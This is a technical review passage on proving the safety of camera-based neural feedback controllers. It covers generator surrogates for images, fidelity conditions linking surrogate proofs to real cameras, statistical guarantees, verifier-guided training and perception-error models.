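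Another way to save work is to tighten only the bounds that are too loose to prove safety. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) tests this on a robot with three state variables that moves past two obstacles. The method keeps the starting region whole and computes quick, loose bounds until one touches an obstacle, and only then recomputes that bound over several steps at once. It finished in 9.3 seconds. Dividing the region evenly into 6 × 6 × 18 pieces and following each for 52 steps required 33,696 set calculations, which took 540 seconds and used all 32 GB of memory. The robot's controller is a small network that takes the state directly as input, so the saving may not carry over to an image generator, where each multi-step calculation is far larger.

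Backward analysis doesn't remove the problem either. In the FABRIC experiments, which also use controllers that read the state directly, it helped most on a car model with four state variables. Checking that the car avoids unsafe states and checking that it reaches its goal were each up to seven times faster than with forward analysis alone. But forward analysis can check both properties in one run, so checking both was two to three times faster overall. On an aircraft model with six variables, the avoidance check was up to 1.7 times faster, but the goal check was slower, and checking both took up to twice as long as with forward analysis alone.

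## When a proof carries over to the real camera

A cell that is safe in the surrogate system could still be unsafe for the vehicle, because the real camera h never records exactly the images that the generator G produces. The result does carry over under the condition that Ma and colleagues assume, which requires some latent vector to bring the generated image close to the real one:

for every s and e, there is a z in Z with ‖h(s, e) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε,

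where Z is the latent box and ε is the largest distance allowed.

### The proof by induction

Let R_k be the set of states that the real system can be in after k steps. The surrogate's set R̂_k starts from the same region, but each step widens every generated image by ε:

R̂_{k+1} = all states f(s, C(x)), with s in R̂_k, z in Z and ‖x − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

We can show by induction that R̂_k contains R_k at every step. This holds at step 0, because both sets are the starting region. Suppose it holds at step k, and let s′ be any state the real system can reach at step k + 1. The system reached s′ from some state s in R_k, under some environment e, so s′ = f(s, C(h(s, e))). By assumption, s is also in R̂_k. By the condition, the real image h(s, e) is within ε of G(s, z) for some z, so h(s, e) is one of the images x in the formula. Therefore s′ is in R̂_{k+1}. So if no widened set contains an unsafe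 state, the real system is safe for the same number of steps.

The argument uses a new z from the latent box at every step, so it supports only an analysis that lets z change freely between steps.

The condition doesn't limit what else G can produce, but a useful generator has to cover the camera's images and few others. A generator with one latent per pixel could copy its latents into the image. It would meet the condition with ε = 0, but its image set for every state would contain every possible image, so hardly any proof would succeed.

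### Why test images cannot establish the condition

The condition covers infinitely many states and environments, but a test covers only a finite number of images, so passing it supports only a statistical claim. If n independent test images all lie within ε of a generated image, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/n of all images from the same source lie farther away. For 2,000 test images, that is 0.15%. A 16-second taxiing run uses 16 images, so the chance that at least one of them breaks the condition could be as high as 2.4%. For a braking run of 238 steps, it could be as high as 36%. These figures assume that the images in a run resemble the test images, which may be false if the aircraft drifts towards the edge of the runway.

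Ma and colleagues tested the condition with 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 16, 32 and 64 latents. For each image in a separate test set, they used gradient descent to search for the latent vector with the smallest mean squared pixel error. The average error fell steeply with more latents. They call this test pessimistic because the search can miss the best latent vector. That is true for each image, but averaging over images is optimistic because the theorem depends on the worst-case error. If 999 images have an error of 0.001 and one has an error of 0.1, the average is only 0.0011, and the one bad image may be the one in which the car ahead is missing. The first version of their paper had the same theorem but no test of the condition.

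Katz and colleagues had already measured a similar quantity they call recall, which is the share of training images within a chosen distance of some generated image. They used a verifier to find the nearest generated image, and they report that cutting the latent range to between −0.8 and 0.8 did not lower recall much. This is good evidence about the 10,000 training images but proves nothing about any others.

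Whether a proof carries over also depends on which states the training images cover. In Ma and colleagues' taxiing task, the images cover positions up to 10 m from the centreline, but the safety threshold is 12.5 m. For lane following in CARLA, the images reach 0.8 m from the lane centre and the threshold is 1 m. A reachable set can therefore enter a strip where the generator had no training images and still count as safe. A test set recorded over the same range as the training data would not check the condition in that strip.

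### What widening costs

In Ma and colleagues' method, the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the network's output, and the dynamics turn those bounds into the next set of states. They don't mention ε in their step-by-step description, and they give no value for it in the paper. They seem to have verified the generated images without widening them. If so, their theorem doesn't yet apply to the results, which are about the surrogate system.

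Including ε would make the proofs harder. If ε limits the change in each pixel separately, the taxiing network gains 128 inputs, one per pixel, in addition to its two state variables and two latents. These inputs would again allow the small, independent pixel changes that Julian and colleagues used to steer the taxiing aircraft off the runway, so the proof would fail for a large enough ε even if the generator were perfect.

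The fidelity scores give an idea of how large ε might have to be. Akinwande and colleagues' colour braking generator has a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.118. Over the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image, this is a Euclidean distance of

0.118 × √3072 ≈ 6.5.

Removing a car that fills 7 × 7 pixels and differs from its background by half the brightness range would change the image by only about 6.1, which is less than the estimated ε of 6.5. The widened set would therefore include pictures of an empty road, and no controller can brake correctly for a car that isn't in the picture. The true ε could be lower than 6.5, because searching for the best latent would reduce it, or higher, because 6.5 reflects a typical error and the condition needs the largest one.

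### Comparing actions instead of images

The camera affects the next state only through the controller's action, so a weaker condition is enough:

for every s and e, there is a z in Z with |C(h(s, e)) − C(G(s, z))| ≤ η.

The same induction works if the analysis widens the range of actions by η instead of the images by ε. If the controller's action changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, the image condition implies the action condition with η = Lε, but the converse is false. For example, if the camera records clouds, the generator always draws a clear sky, and the controller ignores the sky, then ε is large but η is zero.

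Widening the action is also much simpler, because it adds one uncertain number after the network instead of 128 before it. In taxiing, the earlier small-angle calculation gives a drift of up to about 1.35 m from the centreline for each degree of steering error. An η of 1 degree would use up a modest part of the 10 m of runway on either side.

One can test this condition without searching for latents, because the grid analysis already gives a minimum and maximum steering angle for each cell. The test runs the controller on a real image, looks up the cell for the image's state, and measures how far the controller's steering angle falls outside that cell's range. The largest excess over many images estimates the η that the proof needs. As with ε, samples can show that a chosen η is too small but can't prove that it is large enough.

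Training with the control loss of Geng and colleagues brings a generator closer to meeting this condition, but the loss reduces the average error, while the condition limits the maximum. On MountainCar, where actions range from −1 to 1, their average action error of 0.018 could come from an error of 1.8 in 1% of states and none in the rest.

The weaker condition is specific to one controller, as is a decoder trained with this loss. If a retrained controller starts to react to clouds, η can increase sharply, even though the image condition would still hold.

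#### Comparing whole runs

In the 2025 version of their work, Geng and colleagues correct the proof using Δ, their 95% bound on the distance between the surrogate's path and the real one. They compute Δ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that sorts the distances from k pairs of runs and takes the one at position 0.95(k + 1), rounded up. Enlarging the surrogate's final reachable set by Δ gives a set that should contain the real system's final state with 95% probability.

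The table shows the share of successful cells that the method could identify before and after adding Δ. (The paper describes its scores inconsistently, but only this reading fits a fall after the sets grow.)

| Task | Δ | Requirement after 20 steps | Without Δ | With Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 0.093 | pole within 0.21 radians of upright | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | 0.022 | position at least 0.5 | 96% | 94% |
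| Pendulum | 0.049 | angle within 0.15 radians of upright | 93% | 65% |

On CartPole, Δ takes up 44% of the allowed angle, so few cells have enough clearance left. Geng and colleagues attribute the large Δ to the task itself, in which small errors grow quickly.

The 95% applies to a starting state drawn at random from the whole region, not to each cell. CartPole has 3,600 cells, so every start in one cell could fall in the other 5%. The 2026 version leaves this step out, states that its proofs hold only for the surrogate system, and lists the transfer to the real system as future work.

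### Random starting states, every latent

Ma and colleagues avoid the cost of a grid over all starting states by sampling. They draw N starting states at random and, for each one, try to prove that the system stays safe for K steps under every latent vector in the box. If V of the N proofs succeed, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new random start is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

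This guarantee is called semi-probabilistic because it is statistical about the starting state and worst-case about the environment. It treats the two differently because one can sample starting states from recorded data, but nobody knows how likely each lighting condition or road texture is. For the real camera, the bound also depends on the ε condition.

With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is

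√(3.69 / 4000) ≈ 0.030.

If 1,800 of the 2,000 proofs succeed, at least 87% of starts are safe, with 95% confidence. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which makes the method practical for a drone with three position coordinates and an orientation. But the guarantee doesn't identify which unsampled starts are safe, and it applies only if the vehicle's actual starts follow the sampled distribution.

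With 2,000 samples, this formula can never give a lower limit above 97%. Reaching 99% would take about 18,400 samples, all with successful proofs. Much of this gap arises because the formula is loose when nearly every proof succeeds. An exact binomial calculation for 2,000 successes out of 2,000 gives a lower limit of 99.85% at the same confidence, with no further verification.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

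The bounds that a verifier computes can also help to train the controller. They are differentiable, so a training program can work out how a small change to each controller weight would tighten them. Ma and colleagues start from a controller that already drives well and continue training with the loss

λ₁ L_perf + λ₂ L_safety.

The first term preserves performance. For a task such as lane following, the second is

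L_safety = (|upper bound| + |lower bound|) / (K − 1),

where the bounds limit the vehicle's distance from the lane centre over K steps. If they are −2 m and 3 m for K = 11, the loss is 0.5. Training reduces it by steering the vehicle closer to the centre or by making the controller respond less to the latents.

This training works better when the program keeps a list of starting states with high safety losses and draws part of each batch from it, favouring those with the highest losses. It also helps to start with a small K and raise it in stages, because bounds over many steps are loose at first and give a poor training signal.

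Ma and colleagues plot the probability bound against K for taxiing, CARLA lanes, the F1Tenth car and the drone, but don't give the values. The bound cannot rise as K grows, since a run that is safe for K + 1 steps is also safe for K. The curves for their controllers are clearly higher than those for controllers trained with three existing methods for safe control. One of these methods, VSRL, could not train a drone controller because it requires a proof over every possible 64 × 64 image. The drone's safety requirements are an altitude between 0.2 and 15 m and limits on roll and pitch. They don't include avoiding the obstacle, so the bound is not a guarantee against a collision.

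Training the controller against the generator also makes the generator's accuracy more important. If a latent shifts the apparent position of the lane, training rewards the controller for ignoring that shift, and the controller may then respond too weakly when the real vehicle moves. This would make the real system less safe even though the surrogate system looked safer. Anyone using the action condition should therefore measure η after this training, on real images not used in it.

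### Sampling perception errors directly

The generator is unnecessary if one can measure how often the perception network makes each kind of error. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) treat the camera and the perception network as a single unit that turns a state into a random estimate. They divide the states into tiles, collect many estimates in each tile, and count how often each size of error occurs.

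Suppose an error of a certain size occurs in 10 of 100 samples. Its true probability could be higher or lower than 10%, so Peper and colleagues compute a confidence interval for it. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of success that those ranges allow. The data give 95% confidence that the system succeeds with at least this probability.

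As printed, their algorithm divides the 5% risk of error among the possible estimates in a tile but not among the tiles. The 95% confidence level therefore seems to apply to each tile separately, and the chance that all the intervals are correct at once could be much lower. Dividing the risk among the tiles as well would fix this but would widen the intervals.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on two small systems. In the first, which has no camera, an agent moves towards a waypoint using position estimates with artificial noise. The method guarantees a 69% chance of success from the farthest starting point, although all the simulated runs in the unshifted test sets succeeded. The second system is MountainCar with noise added to the images. The method guarantees a 99.9% chance of reaching the goal from two starting states, but both are easy because the car, at its initial speed, would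 arrive in about three or four of the 200 steps allowed.

The method can also check whether the model still fits a new environment. It uses new data to compute a range of plausible error probabilities for each tile, then measures how much of that range lies inside the original intervals. In the waypoint task, the median overlap across tiles was 65% to 78% in unchanged environments and zero in ten shifted ones. These shifts were large, and even the mildest cut the success rate to about 50%. The median can also be high when the model is wrong in nearly half of the tiles, perhaps including the dangerous ones.

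Unlike a generator, this approach measures the actual camera and perception network, so there is no image gap to bound. The measurements also remain valid if engineers change only the rule that turns estimates into actions. But a new perception network needs new measurements, and the amount of data required is a serious obstacle. Peper and colleagues collected 200 estimates per tile in the waypoint task. At that rate, the taxiing grid would need about 3.3 million labelled images.

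The model also draws a new environment at every step. Suppose the perception network fails in 1% of lighting conditions, and five failures in a row cause a crash. With independent draws, the chance that five particular images all fail is 1 in 10 billion. If the lighting stays the same for the whole run, that chance is 1 in 100. A generator-based proof covers lasting conditions as long as its latents can represent them, because it allows every sequence of latents.

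### Simulated frames and photographs

In most of this work, the "real" camera images come from a simulator (X-Plane, CARLA or one of the OpenAI Gym tasks). Even if someone proved the ε condition for one of these generators, the safety result would carry over only to that simulator.

A second condition could cover the rest of the gap, namely that for every real image, the simulator can produce one within ε₂ of it at the same state. If the generator can also match every simulated image to within ε₁, then it matches every real image to within ε₁ + ε₂. Measuring ε₂ requires photographs with accurately known states, which simulators were meant to make unnecessary.

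Santa Cruz and colleagues tested their pose estimator with a real camera, but their theorem does not cover the closed loop. Among the closed-loop results here, only the F1Tenth experiment by Ma and colleagues uses photographs, and it has only 400. If all 400 were new test images and all met the ε condition, up to 0.75% of other images could still violate it, which is more than one image in a 200-step run. Some of the photographs were also used to train the generator, so fewer than 400 can serve as an independent test. Any errors in the hand labels would also mean that the generator was tested at the wrong state.
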